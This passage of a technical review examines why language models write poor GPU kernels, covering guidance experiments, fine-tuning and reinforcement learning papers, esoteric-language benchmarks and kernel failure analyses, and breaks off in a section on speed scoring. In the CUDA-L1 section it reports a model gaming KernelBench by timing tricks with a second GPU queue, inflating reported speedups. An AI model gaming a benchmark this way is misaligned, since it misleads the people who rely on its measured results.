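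Suppose you ask two models for a running minimum on a GPU. Model A has no knowledge of parallel scans, while model B can explain them when asked but writes a loop anyway. A hint that describes the scan will fix both kernels, and the benchmark will record the same gain for both, even though only model A was missing the knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues don't distinguish between the two cases. They write that models struggle to retrieve the right algorithms from their weights, which describes model B, but conclude that the models suffer from a scarcity of domain knowledge, which describes model A. The difference matters because model A needs new facts, from training or the prompt, while a reminder or more time to think might be enough for model B.

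An easy way to tell models A and B apart would be to name the technique without explaining it, since the hint "Use a parallel scan" would be enough for model B but wouldn't help model A. The staged guidance in Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish them because even its first stage explains the algorithm in full.

In separate runs across all 26 tasks, each model wrote a design without guidance, and Qwen3.8-Max marked it against the expert's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39 on the Muon task, which looks like a real lack of the idea, but it averaged 67 overall. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 and 72, yet GPT-6 Astra's unguided kernels were twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's (2.68 against 1.31). That difference more likely comes from skill in carrying out a design, including measuring and tuning, than from knowledge of how a good kernel works.

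Another approach is to have the model write the guidance itself. If it has learned the facts but doesn't recall them unprompted, writing them down first should help. In *SkillsBench*, self-written guidance lowered scores by 8 to 12 points on the same three combinations that gained from the human-written skills. This drop doesn't settle whether the models lacked the knowledge. Missing knowledge alone should leave scores about the same, so the notes must also have been misleading or distracting, which could have hidden any benefit from correct facts.

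Agents write better notes after they have tried the task. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 make four attempts, compare the best with the worst, write down what made the difference, and then repeat the process using its notes. They told it to leave out anything a model would know from training. They tested this on three tasks from KernelBench, a set of PyTorch operations to rewrite as faster GPU kernels. With the notes, fresh agents' average speedup over PyTorch rose from 1.16 to 1.51. Most of that gain came from one task, a recurrent neural network, where the speedup rose from 1.33 to 2.23. Three tasks are very few, but the agent found the knowledge it was missing by running code, without any GPU knowledge supplied by a human.

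None of these experiments also tests whether added knowledge helps more on GPU programming than on general programming, as it must to close the gap. SkillsBench reports gains of 18 to 25 points from guidance on ordinary professional tasks that involve no GPU code. If guidance helps that much everywhere, higher scores on GPU tasks don't show that models especially lack GPU knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues would need a second set of tasks, such as 26 ordinary Python programs with expert notes of the same quality.

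## Does further training on GPU code close the gap?

Training on GPU code is a second way to test whether models fail at it because they lack knowledge. Unlike text in a prompt, which helps only with the task at hand, training changes the model itself. If lack of knowledge is the cause, a model trained on thousands of kernels should do much better on new ones.

Better scores after training would not prove the idea, though. Training can also teach a model the benchmark's answer format, give it practice with facts it already had, or show it solutions to the test problems.

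### How the training works

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on examples, such as task descriptions paired with working kernels. A language model gives every possible next token a probability p, and fine-tuning adjusts the model to raise p for the tokens in the example answers by reducing the sum of −log p over those tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3.

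Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes kernels, a program compiles, tests and times them, and training makes the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write Triton in this way. A kernel that fails to compile or gives wrong output earns 0. A correct kernel earns

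$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + s - 1.8)}}$$

where s is its speedup over PyTorch's own compiler. A correct but extremely slow kernel earns about 0.31. One that matches the compiler earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77.

This method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because a model whose kernels all score 0 has nothing to learn from. Tehrani and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models soon stopped improving, and chose GPT-5 partly because it could already use Triton's syntax. After training, its single-attempt success rate on KernelBench tasks rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. This gain suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge but used it unreliably. It could also search the web during training, so it may have learned some new facts.

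### Fine-tuning for CUDABench

*From Tokens to Regions* (June 2026) provides the clearest test of fine-tuning on CUDA. Chen, Zhu and colleagues collected kernels from GitHub, Hugging Face, existing datasets and PyTorch, and kept 6,278 that compiled and passed tests. They also reran CUDABench's Level 1 prompts.

Standard fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, although a wrong word in a comment matters much less than a wrong thread number. The team's method, CuSeT, uses different weights:

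| Where the token is | Model's probability above 0.1 | Model's probability 0.1 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| In the kernel or its launch settings | 2 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

CuSeT also gives more weight to examples that contain a difficult stretch. It finds the 256 consecutive tokens to which the model gives the lowest average probability, and multiplies the example's weight by 1 minus that average. An example whose hardest stretch averages 0.6 counts four times as much as one whose hardest stretch averages 0.9.

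Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B gave high probabilities to most of the CUDA-specific tokens in a set of NVIDIA kernels. It gave much lower probabilities to tokens in certain stretches, such as those that reserve shared memory or set up the launch. This suggests that even a small model has learned a lot of CUDA and has gaps in particular places, although predicting the next token of a correct kernel is easier than writing the whole kernel.

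These are the percentages of Level 1 tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no extra training | 32 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| The same, standard fine-tuning | 32 | 68.0 | 79.6 |
| The same, CuSeT | 32 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (general coding) | 80 | 63.4 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general, reasoning mode) | 685 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
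| Kevin (other CUDA training) | 32 | 68.8 | 78.2 |
| KernelCoder (other CUDA training) | 32 | 70.6 | 79.8 |

With one attempt, the CuSeT model beat a general model with about 20 times as many parameters by 9 points. With three attempts, the lead disappeared, so its advantage over the larger models is mainly that it gets more tasks right the first time. The strongest general models still scored higher. In the earlier CUDABench results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 85.8% of Level 1 and GPT-5.2 solved 79.8%. The two sets of results seem comparable, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same in both.

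The 15-point gain is little evidence of whether training makes up for not knowing an algorithm, because Level 1 prompts already describe the algorithm and give guidance on threads and memory. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not report results for Level 3, where a lack of knowledge should matter most.

The training tasks may also resemble the test tasks. Both the training set and CUDABench draw on open-source GPU code and PyTorch operators, and the paper describes no check for overlap. A model trained on NVIDIA's Haar sample, for example, would have seen the output layout that the benchmark expects.

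### Learning the format or learning CUDA

Seed-Coder-8B, one of the smaller models, solved 2.8% of Level 1 before training and 61.2% after standard fine-tuning, but much of that gain probably didn't come from learning more CUDA. At first only 4.0% of its kernels compiled, compared with 69% and 80% for two other coding models of about the same size. It is unlikely that it knew so much less CUDA than they did. It more likely gave its answers in a form that the test script couldn't use.

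Almost all of the 58-point gain came from producing kernels that compiled. Before training, only 20 kernels compiled, and 14 of them (70%) were correct. After standard fine-tuning, 65.5% of the kernels that compiled were correct.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is a different case, because 92.6% of its kernels compiled before any extra training. With CuSeT, the share of compiled kernels that were correct rose from 65% to 79%. The change in compile rate alone would have raised its score by about 2 points instead of 15, so the model must have learned more than how to write code that compiles.

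A control would help show what the model learned. One copy could train on CUDA kernels and another on the same number of serial C++ programs, with the answers in the same format. Any gain on CUDABench that both copies shared would come from the format or general coding practice, and only the difference between them would come from training on CUDA. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of training on CUDA code but did not include such a control.

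### When more examples stop helping

GPU code is scarce in public collections. Tehrani and colleagues count about 96 million Python samples in one large public dataset, compared with 18,162 in a dataset of PyTorch programs and Triton kernels. If this scarcity causes the gap, training on more GPU code should keep helping until the gap closes.

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with HPC-Coder-V2, the parallel-code models that they evaluated on ParEval. They had four language models write new programming problems and solutions inspired by 125,000 snippets of public code. This produced about 122,000 examples, and they added two sets of general coding problems.

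They then varied the number of training examples in MPI, the message-passing form that models usually do worst on, from none to 12,000. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved up to about 6,000 examples, then levelled off, and got worse at 12,000. A model with 6.7 billion parameters didn't improve at all.

The larger model's result suggests that it needed more than additional exposure to MPI. But other language models wrote the 12,000 examples, and if those models were weak at MPI, the examples may have contained little worth learning. The quality of the examples clearly made a difference, since models trained on problems written by Llama-3-70B did up to six points better on parallel code than models trained on problems written by DBRX, another language model.

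The training problems, like ParEval's, involved writing, translating or parallelising code. Copying is less of a worry because ParEval's designers had altered the standard exercises to prevent it.

### Reinforcement learning for speed

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained DeepSeek-V3 to write faster CUDA kernels. They first had six models, one of them DeepSeek-V3 itself, write kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on the 2,105 that worked. In the second stage, it trained on its own correct kernels. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded speed, and each prompt included earlier kernels with their speedups for the model to compare. These are the results on KernelBench:

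| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct (of 250) | Faster than PyTorch by more than 1% (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99 | 9 |
| No extra training, but scored earlier kernels in the prompt | 247 | 113 |
| After stage 1 | 240 | 50 |
| After stage 2 | 247 | 175 |
| After stage 3 | 249 | 226 |

The model was tested on the same 250 tasks that supplied its training data. A model that has trained on working solutions to a task should be able to solve it again, so the jump from 99 to 240 can't show that training would help with new kernels. Li, Sun and colleagues say the model's skill extends to unseen kernels, but they report results only for the same 250 tasks on five types of GPU.

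Further training wasn't necessary for correctness. The same model without it got 247 tasks right when it could build on earlier kernels and their scores over repeated rounds. Training made a bigger difference to speed, where the final model beat PyTorch on twice as many tasks.

The model also learned to exploit the benchmark. KernelBench timed only one queue of GPU work, so the model wrote kernels that used a second queue and appeared to finish sooner than they did. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels did this. The original abstract of *CUDA-L1* gave an average speedup of 17.7, which the team later lowered to 3.12.

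Tehrani and colleagues were more careful about overlap. They compared every training problem with the KernelBench tasks and removed close matches, so GPT-5's 33-point gain is better evidence that training carries over to new kernels. However, they also used KernelBench as their validation set, and choosing a version of the model based on those tasks would somewhat inflate its score.

### Instructions for one generation of chips

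Models may lack knowledge of the new instructions on a new chip because there has been little time for public examples to appear. *PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use such instructions through PTX, the low-level language between CUDA and the chip's own machine code. The tasks were a matrix multiplication and four versions of the attention step. Two of the attention versions run forward, as when a model produces text, and the two harder ones run backward, as when a model learns from its errors.

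Each prompt contained 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of information about the chip, including rules for using the new instructions and ready-made code for calling them. The model had eight tries per run, with error messages after each one, and the score is the share of all tries that were correct. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026, wrote no correct kernels for the five tasks on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all five at least some of the time, although the two models are less than a point apart on SWE-bench Pro, a general test of software engineering.

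Zhang, Dong and colleagues then collected Qwen's failed kernels and the error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired the kernels, and GLM-5.2 wrote out the reasoning from each failure to its repair. The team fine-tuned Qwen on 158 of these repairs, all from the four attention tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct tries after this training and with other ways of helping the model.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Forward | Forward, causal | Backward | Backward, causal |
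|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts and expert advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts and notes on a similar repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts, the notes and the repaired kernel | 29.2 | 27.1 | 20.8 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuned, facts only | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned, facts and expert advice | 19.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

(In the causal versions, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it.)

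Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had the facts in its prompt and still failed. The facts did help a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a separate test. When it had only the chip's basic parameters, it never used the new instructions. With the full set of facts, 38.5% of its tries were correct, and all of the correct kernels used those instructions. Qwen seems to have lacked the skill to turn the facts into a working kernel, and fine-tuning supplied a little of it. Putting a repaired kernel in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but that nearly gives the model the answer.

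The fine-tuned model's scores are low even on the four tasks in the table, which it trained on. It also wrote correct kernels for matrix multiplication, which was not in its training data, in 13.5% of tries. It solved all four attention tasks when the vectors had 64 numbers instead of 128. With 96 numbers, an awkward size because the chip's matrix instructions work on tiles of 64, it solved the forward tasks but neither of the backward ones. Two more training runs with the examples in a different order gave the same pattern.

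As with HPC-Coder-V2, adding data did not always improve results. Training on a set of 259 repairs that was spread less evenly over the tasks left one of the five unsolved. The source of the reasoning also mattered, as the fine-tuned model solved only matrix multiplication when it was trained on explanations Qwen wrote itself instead of ones from GLM-5.2.

### A specialised model against a general one

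If further training on GPU code closes the gap, models with that training should beat general ones. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoTriton with a general Claude model on 176 Triton tasks. AutoTriton's developers had trained it for Triton with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a single pass at each task, AutoTriton got 17.0% right and Claude 22.7%. AutoTriton's code compiled 36.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% for Claude's.

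The difference is about ten tasks, seven of them in the maths category, where each task mostly applies a formula to every element. AutoTriton solved two of the ten matrix multiplication tasks, while Claude solved none. The total difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that the general model is better at Triton, but the specialised training clearly didn't give AutoTriton an overall lead.

The training may still have closed most of AutoTriton's gap with Claude. Wang and colleagues did not test its base model before the Triton training, so the comparison doesn't show how much it gained. On a different test, KernelBench, a specialised model has done as well as a general one. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model for Triton, and found it competitive with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

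### What happens to general coding skill

Training on GPU code can also narrow the gap by making a model worse at general coding. To rule this out, researchers would need to run a general benchmark such as HumanEval before and after training. The papers on CuSeT, CUDA-L1 and PTXBench don't report such scores.

There are signs that specialized training makes models worse at other kinds of code. Magicoder-6.7B and HPC-Coder-V2-6.7B start from the same base model, but Magicoder's extra training used only general problems. HPC-Coder-V2 did better than Magicoder on ParEval's parallel prompts but worse on its serial ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found a similar effect within GPU programming. After training on PTX, Qwen wrote correct Triton kernels less often on all five tasks, although its fastest correct kernels for the two causal tasks got much faster.

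Studies of other specialised code disagree about how large the loss is. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a company's own code lowered HumanEval scores by 24.1% on average. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on FORM, a little-used language for symbolic algebra, lowered its HumanEval score from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem. That training changed only 0.5% of the model's parameters. The CuSeT and PTXBench teams used a similar method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so their models may have lost little. But Qwen's Triton scores dropped, so LoRA alone doesn't guarantee a small loss.

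## Do programming skills fail to carry over to unfamiliar ways of computing?

Some models fail at GPU code even when they have the facts, as Qwen3.6-27B did with the H100's newer instructions. One possible reason is weak generalisation, meaning a model is good only at the kinds of program it has practised and can't apply that skill to a machine that works differently.

Putting full documentation in the prompt should fix most of a model's failures if the model only lacks facts, but not if its skill doesn't generalise. In the second case, the model should also fail more often as more parts of a program have to fit together, because a manual describes the parts separately and the programmer has to work out how they interact.

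A higher failure rate on longer programs is weak evidence by itself that a model is bad at combining parts, because longer programs have more places to go wrong. If a model gets each part right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get two parts right about 90% of the time and ten parts right about 60% of the time. Programs in which each part is correct alone but the combination is wrong would be better evidence.

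### The same problems in strange languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which almost nobody uses and which were made awkward on purpose. The problems range from printing a greeting to merging two sorted lists, with 20 at each of four difficulty levels. An answer counts only if it passes all six of the problem's tests.

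The best known of these is Brainfuck. It has eight one-character instructions and a row of memory cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. The program can move along the row, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a loop until the current cell reaches 0. There are no variables. To add the cell on the right to the current cell, a programmer writes:

```
>[-<+>]<
```

This moves to the right cell, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 1 to the left cell. If the cells hold 5 and 7, the loop runs seven times and leaves 12 in the left cell.

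A program that reads "5 7" and prints "12" is much harder to write. The input arrives as characters, which the computer stores as the numbers 53 and 55 for 5 and 7. Adding those gives 108, which prints as the letter l. A correct program has to convert each digit to its value, handle minus signs and numbers such as 999 that don't fit in one cell, and turn the answer back into characters.

The table gives the best score that any model reached with any of the five prompting methods. The repository counts cover GitHub projects tagged with the language.

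| Language | How a program works | GitHub repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary | 684,596 | 100 |
| JavaScript | Ordinary | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | Eight instructions and a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions lie on a grid, and the program can run in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
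| Unlambda | Functions act on functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | The program reads like a play | 11 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in both common languages. Each prompt for a strange language included that language's documentation, with the full instruction set, examples and common mistakes, but with that alone no model scored above 6.2% in any of them. GPT-5.4 reached 11.2%, or nine problems, after up to five rounds of feedback from the Befunge-98 interpreter, the program that runs the code. All nine were among the 20 easiest problems, and no model solved any of the other 60 in any strange language.

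The models failed even with the documentation in the prompt, and they did worse as the problems became more complex. Both results fit weak generalisation, though the test has some odd features.

Sharma and Chopra also tried adding three solved examples to the prompt. They report an average gain of 0.8 points, but the scores in their results table give a gain of about 0.25. The examples they list appear to be three of the benchmark's own easy problems, such as adding two numbers, although the paper also says the examples reveal no solutions. A model that copied them would have scored 3.8%, but the average score with examples was about 1.5%. In Whitespace, all five models scored 0 even with the examples in the prompt. It seems more likely that something went wrong with Whitespace's invisible characters, in the prompt or in the answers, than that GPT-5.4 couldn't copy a short program.

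Worked examples help when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a condensed language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

### Are the languages hard for anyone?

In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra respond to the objection that low scores in Brainfuck may reflect the language more than the models. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't push scores down to almost nothing, since AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on a 56-year-old method for multiplying matrices. Models also do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. And when a mathematical task was made gradually more complex, their accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping straight to 0.

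This argument is only partly convincing. A Brainfuck program can need thousands of symbols in exactly the right order, which is a different kind of difficulty from finding the ideas for an olympiad proof. Rust's designers, unlike Brainfuck's, also meant people to use their language. Sharma and Chopra concede that they have not proved the cause. They suggest testing it by inventing a language as complex as a known one and varying how much training a model gets in it.

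One of the two researchers also wrote solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, which suggests that it contains enough for a person to solve them. But that person could run and correct the code, unlike a model working from documentation alone. The paper gives no scores for human programmers. One of its sample solutions may not work, because it contains the line "You are 72", which the same group's later study lists as invalid in the Shakespeare language.

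### Coding agents on the same problems

The first results from coding agents on *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) appeared on its project page in March. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the 80 Brainfuck problems, then the highest score in any of the benchmark's five languages. Three months later, GPT-5.4 running in Codex solved 79 of them.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) report that result in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent received a short reference card for the language and worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could run its programs any number of times and had three attempts per problem at the hidden tests. The table compares the results with the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real bugs in Python projects.

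| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Average over four strange languages (%) | Brainfuck problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | 78.2 | 99.7 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 had solved two Brainfuck problems from documentation alone, so the earlier result can't mean it was unable to learn the language. It solved all 80 Whitespace problems, after previously scoring 0. Two more runs of every test changed no agent's number of solved problems by more than two.

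These agents score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench, the general benchmark, but up to 88 points apart in the strange languages. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6, which could easily be chance with six agents.

The two strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers with 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that tracked which cell held which number and had reusable functions for copying, comparing and printing. The generator's 24,500-character output passed. Few people could write that program by hand, which supports the objection that the prompt-only test was unreasonably hard.

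When the researchers banned generators (programs in a familiar language that write the code for the agents), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The ban also took away the agents' command line, so less effective testing may account for some of the drop. The agents' skill carried over to Brainfuck mainly because they could do most of the work in a familiar language.

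Sharma and colleagues then tried to help three weaker agents. They gave each one written advice drawn from Opus's successful run, such as to use Python as a compiler and to store numbers digit by digit. In another version they added a small library of Python helper code, without any solved problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
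|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the rules of the language and a description of a working method, but the description didn't help. It seems to have lacked the ability to build the tool, rather than the knowledge. Once it had the tool, it matched Opus, although the library's ready-made routines handled digit arithmetic and printing, the hardest part of many of the problems.

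In languages that people use, unfamiliarity may mainly make agents waste effort. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml and found that the amount of text they generated varied widely with the language. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that did not compile.

### How CUDA differs

CUDA is far less strange than any of these languages, since it is close to C++ and has plenty of public code. The kernels that models wrote in Zhu and colleagues' study usually compiled, whereas no model in the prompt-only test wrote a Whitespace program that the interpreter accepted.

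Brainfuck is a closer parallel. When the models wrote programs from documentation alone, 12% to 20% failed to compile, while 55% to 65% ran but gave the wrong output. As with CUDA, the models had learned the notation but not how to write a correct program. The reasons are probably different. Brainfuck has so few instructions that even simple programs become very long, whereas a CUDA kernel can be short and still wrong because of the way its threads interact. Generating the code with Python is unlikely to help as much with CUDA, since the programmer still has to decide what the threads should do.

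### Which GPU tasks fail

KernelBenchX provides more direct evidence on GPU code. Wang and colleagues sorted its 176 Triton tasks into 15 categories by the structure of the calculation. Each task includes a reference implementation, so the model doesn't have to recall the algorithm. A kernel has to match the reference both on ordinary random inputs and on inputs where about one number in a thousand is 50 times larger.

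They compared five methods. AutoTriton and Claude, whose overall scores were close, each had one pass at a task. GEAK and KernelAgent are agent systems built on DeepSeek-V3.2 that revise their kernels. The fifth method, a general code model, solved nothing. These are the percentages of correct kernels for the other four in seven of the categories:

| Category | Tasks | AutoTriton | GEAK | KernelAgent | Claude |
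|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (mostly one formula per element) | 36 | 31 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Activation functions | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Fusion (several operations in one kernel) | 60 | 10 | 23 | 0 | 10 |
| Matrix multiplication | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction (many elements into one) | 6 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| Spatial operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantization | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

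All four methods did worse on fusion than on maths, as we would expect if they generalise weakly. Wang and colleagues also found that, in a statistical model, a task's category alone explained 9.4% of the variation in correctness, while the method alone explained 3.3%.

Part of that difference comes from the number of groups, since 15 categories can fit more random variation than four methods. By chance, category would explain about 2% and method about 0.4%, leaving roughly 7.4% for category and 2.9% for method. Category still explains more than method, but neither explains much. Two of the four methods also use the same underlying model, which may make method look less important than it is.

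The category results don't settle why the hard tasks are hard. Wang and colleagues blame models' failure to keep a whole kernel consistent, but in an appendix they also suggest that some categories need knowledge that is rarer in training data. The number of operations a task fuses measures more directly how many parts have to fit together, but its correlation with failure was only 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in failure.

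The paper describes the simple maths tasks as consistently solved, but the best method solved half of them.

### The quantization tasks

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. To store 0.5, -1 and 0.25 as 8-bit integers, a kernel can scale them so that the largest absolute value, 1, becomes 127, then round to get 64, -127 and 32. Dividing by 127 gives back about 0.504, -1 and 0.252. The kernel has to compute this scale, do its arithmetic on the integers and convert the result back correctly.

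None of the five methods solved any of the six quantization tasks. Ten kernels compiled, ran, and passed a check for code that computes its own scale, but their results were too inaccurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't treat numerical precision as part of the task.

The pass marks may also cause some of the failures. For most of these tasks, one of them limits the root-mean-square error to 0.10, whatever the size of the numbers. When two 256 × 256 matrices of standard normal random numbers are multiplied, the entries of the product typically have a size of about 16, and ordinary 8-bit rounding makes them wrong by about 0.2. That error is just over 1%, but it is twice the limit. The paper doesn't give the matrix sizes or state whether the reference also rounds its numbers. If the reference uses full precision and the matrices are this large, a good kernel would fail.

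### The mean of exponentials

A clearer example of parts that don't fit together is a fusion task in which the kernel raises e to the power of every number in a list and averages the results. GEAK's kernel for it compiled but gave wrong answers. Simplified, with the names changed, its core is:

```python
values = tl.load(inputs + positions, mask=valid, other=0.0)
total = tl.sum(tl.math.exp(values), axis=0)
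if tl.program_id(0) == 0:
    tl.store(output, 0.0)
tl.atomic_add(output, total)
```

Triton runs many copies of this program, called program instances, and each handles a block of elements at once. If the list doesn't fill the last block, the first line puts 0 in the empty positions. The second line computes the exponentials and adds them up for the block. The last line adds the block's total to a shared total, and a later step divides by the length of the list.

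Take a list of five zeros and blocks of four. Since exp(0) is 1, the correct mean is 1.

| | Values loaded | After exp | Block total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Instance 1 | 0, and three fillers of 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

The totals add up to 8, and 8/5 is 1.6. Each filler has wrongly added 1 to a total. Filling with 0 works for a plain sum, because adding 0 changes nothing. Here the kernel has to set the empty positions to 0 after the exponential instead of before it, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 and a mean of 1.

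The mistake is easy to miss on longer lists. With a million elements in blocks of 1,024, there are 448 fillers, and the mean is too high by only 0.00045. If the length is a multiple of the block size, there are no fillers and the answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues discuss only the fillers, but the printed code appears to contain another bug. Every instance adds to a shared total that instance 0 first sets to 0, but the other instances don't wait for the reset. If instance 1 adds its 4 before the reset, that 4 is lost, so the total is 4 and the mean is 0.8. The same code could return 1.6 on one run and 0.8 on the next. Setting the total to 0 before launching the kernel would fix this. If only the fillers were corrected, the result could still be either 1 or 0.8.

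Each line here would be reasonable in some kernel, but the lines are wrong in combination. This looks more like weak generalisation than missing knowledge, since a model that can write these lines probably knows that exp(0) is 1. By contrast, GEAK, Claude and AutoTriton all wrote correct kernels for the logit function, where each output depends on a single input.

### A failure to generalise, or a different skill?

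We can fairly say a skill failed to carry over only if the first test measured it. HumanEval problems don't require a model to coordinate threads, and an ordinary Python loop stops at the end of a list, so there are no empty positions to fill. A model can therefore score 95% on HumanEval without having to avoid either of the bugs in GEAK's kernel. Good Python programmers also have to learn these skills separately.

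The premature reset can happen only in parallel code, but the filler mistake can also happen in ordinary Python, for example when a program pads sentences to the same length and then averages over them. Researchers could therefore test models on the mean of exponentials in both Triton and serial Python with padded blocks. A model that got only the Triton version wrong would have the skill but fail to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. If it got both wrong, the weakness would not be specific to GPUs. KernelBenchX has no such pairs, and ParEval's serial problems don't involve padding.

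Weak generalisation looks less and less like a fixed limit for the best models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 learned four bizarre languages and solved almost every problem in them, and three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested wrote correct Triton kernels for all 26 tasks, with or without expert guidance. In both cases the models could run and correct their code. Weak generalisation is a more plausible explanation for the failures of weaker models, such as Qwen3.6-27B on PTX and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Brainfuck, where Haiku solved only seven problems even with the helper code.

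## How does the gap change when speed counts as well as correctness?

HumanEval doesn't score speed, which rarely matters for short Python exercises because any sensible solution finishes almost at once. But a correct GPU kernel is no use if it runs slower than the code it was meant to replace. In KernelBenchX, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch.

A HumanEval answer passes or fails on its own, but a running time means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether code looks fast or slow. *AdaExplore* (2026) describes an attention kernel, written by a language model, that ran 18 times as fast as a PyTorch version but 6.5 times slower than the expert version in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. The expert kernel was therefore about 118 times as fast as the PyTorch one, so a model can beat PyTorch easily on this task and still be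 far from expert level.

### The roofline model

CUDABench measures speed against the limit of the chip itself, using the roofline model. A kernel has to move data and do arithmetic, and either one can hold it up. The model therefore needs one fact about the kernel, which is how many arithmetic operations it does per byte that it moves to or from global memory:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

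Suppose a kernel adds up the squares of a long list of numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, or 0.5 operations per byte. NVIDIA's A40, the GPU that Zhu and colleagues used, can do 37.4 trillion operations per second, but its memory can move only 696 GB per second. A kernel that reads the whole list from global memory can therefore do at most 696 billion × 0.5 = 348 billion operations per second, which is less than 1% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

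| Task | Operations per byte | Limit on an A40 (billion operations per second) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists | 0.083 | 58 | Memory |
| Summing the squares of a list | 0.5 | 348 | Memory |
| Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 683 | 37,400 | Arithmetic |

The limit switches from memory to arithmetic at about 54 operations per byte. (The matrix figure assumes that every number moves only once. Real kernels move some numbers repeatedly, but even ten times the traffic would leave 68 operations per byte.)

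### CUDABench's speed score

Zhu and colleagues score each correct kernel as its actual speed divided by its attainable speed, count a wrong kernel as 0 and average over all 500 tasks. The table shows this overall score for one attempt. The last two columns show the average for correct kernels only, which is the overall score divided by the share of correct kernels. All figures are percentages.

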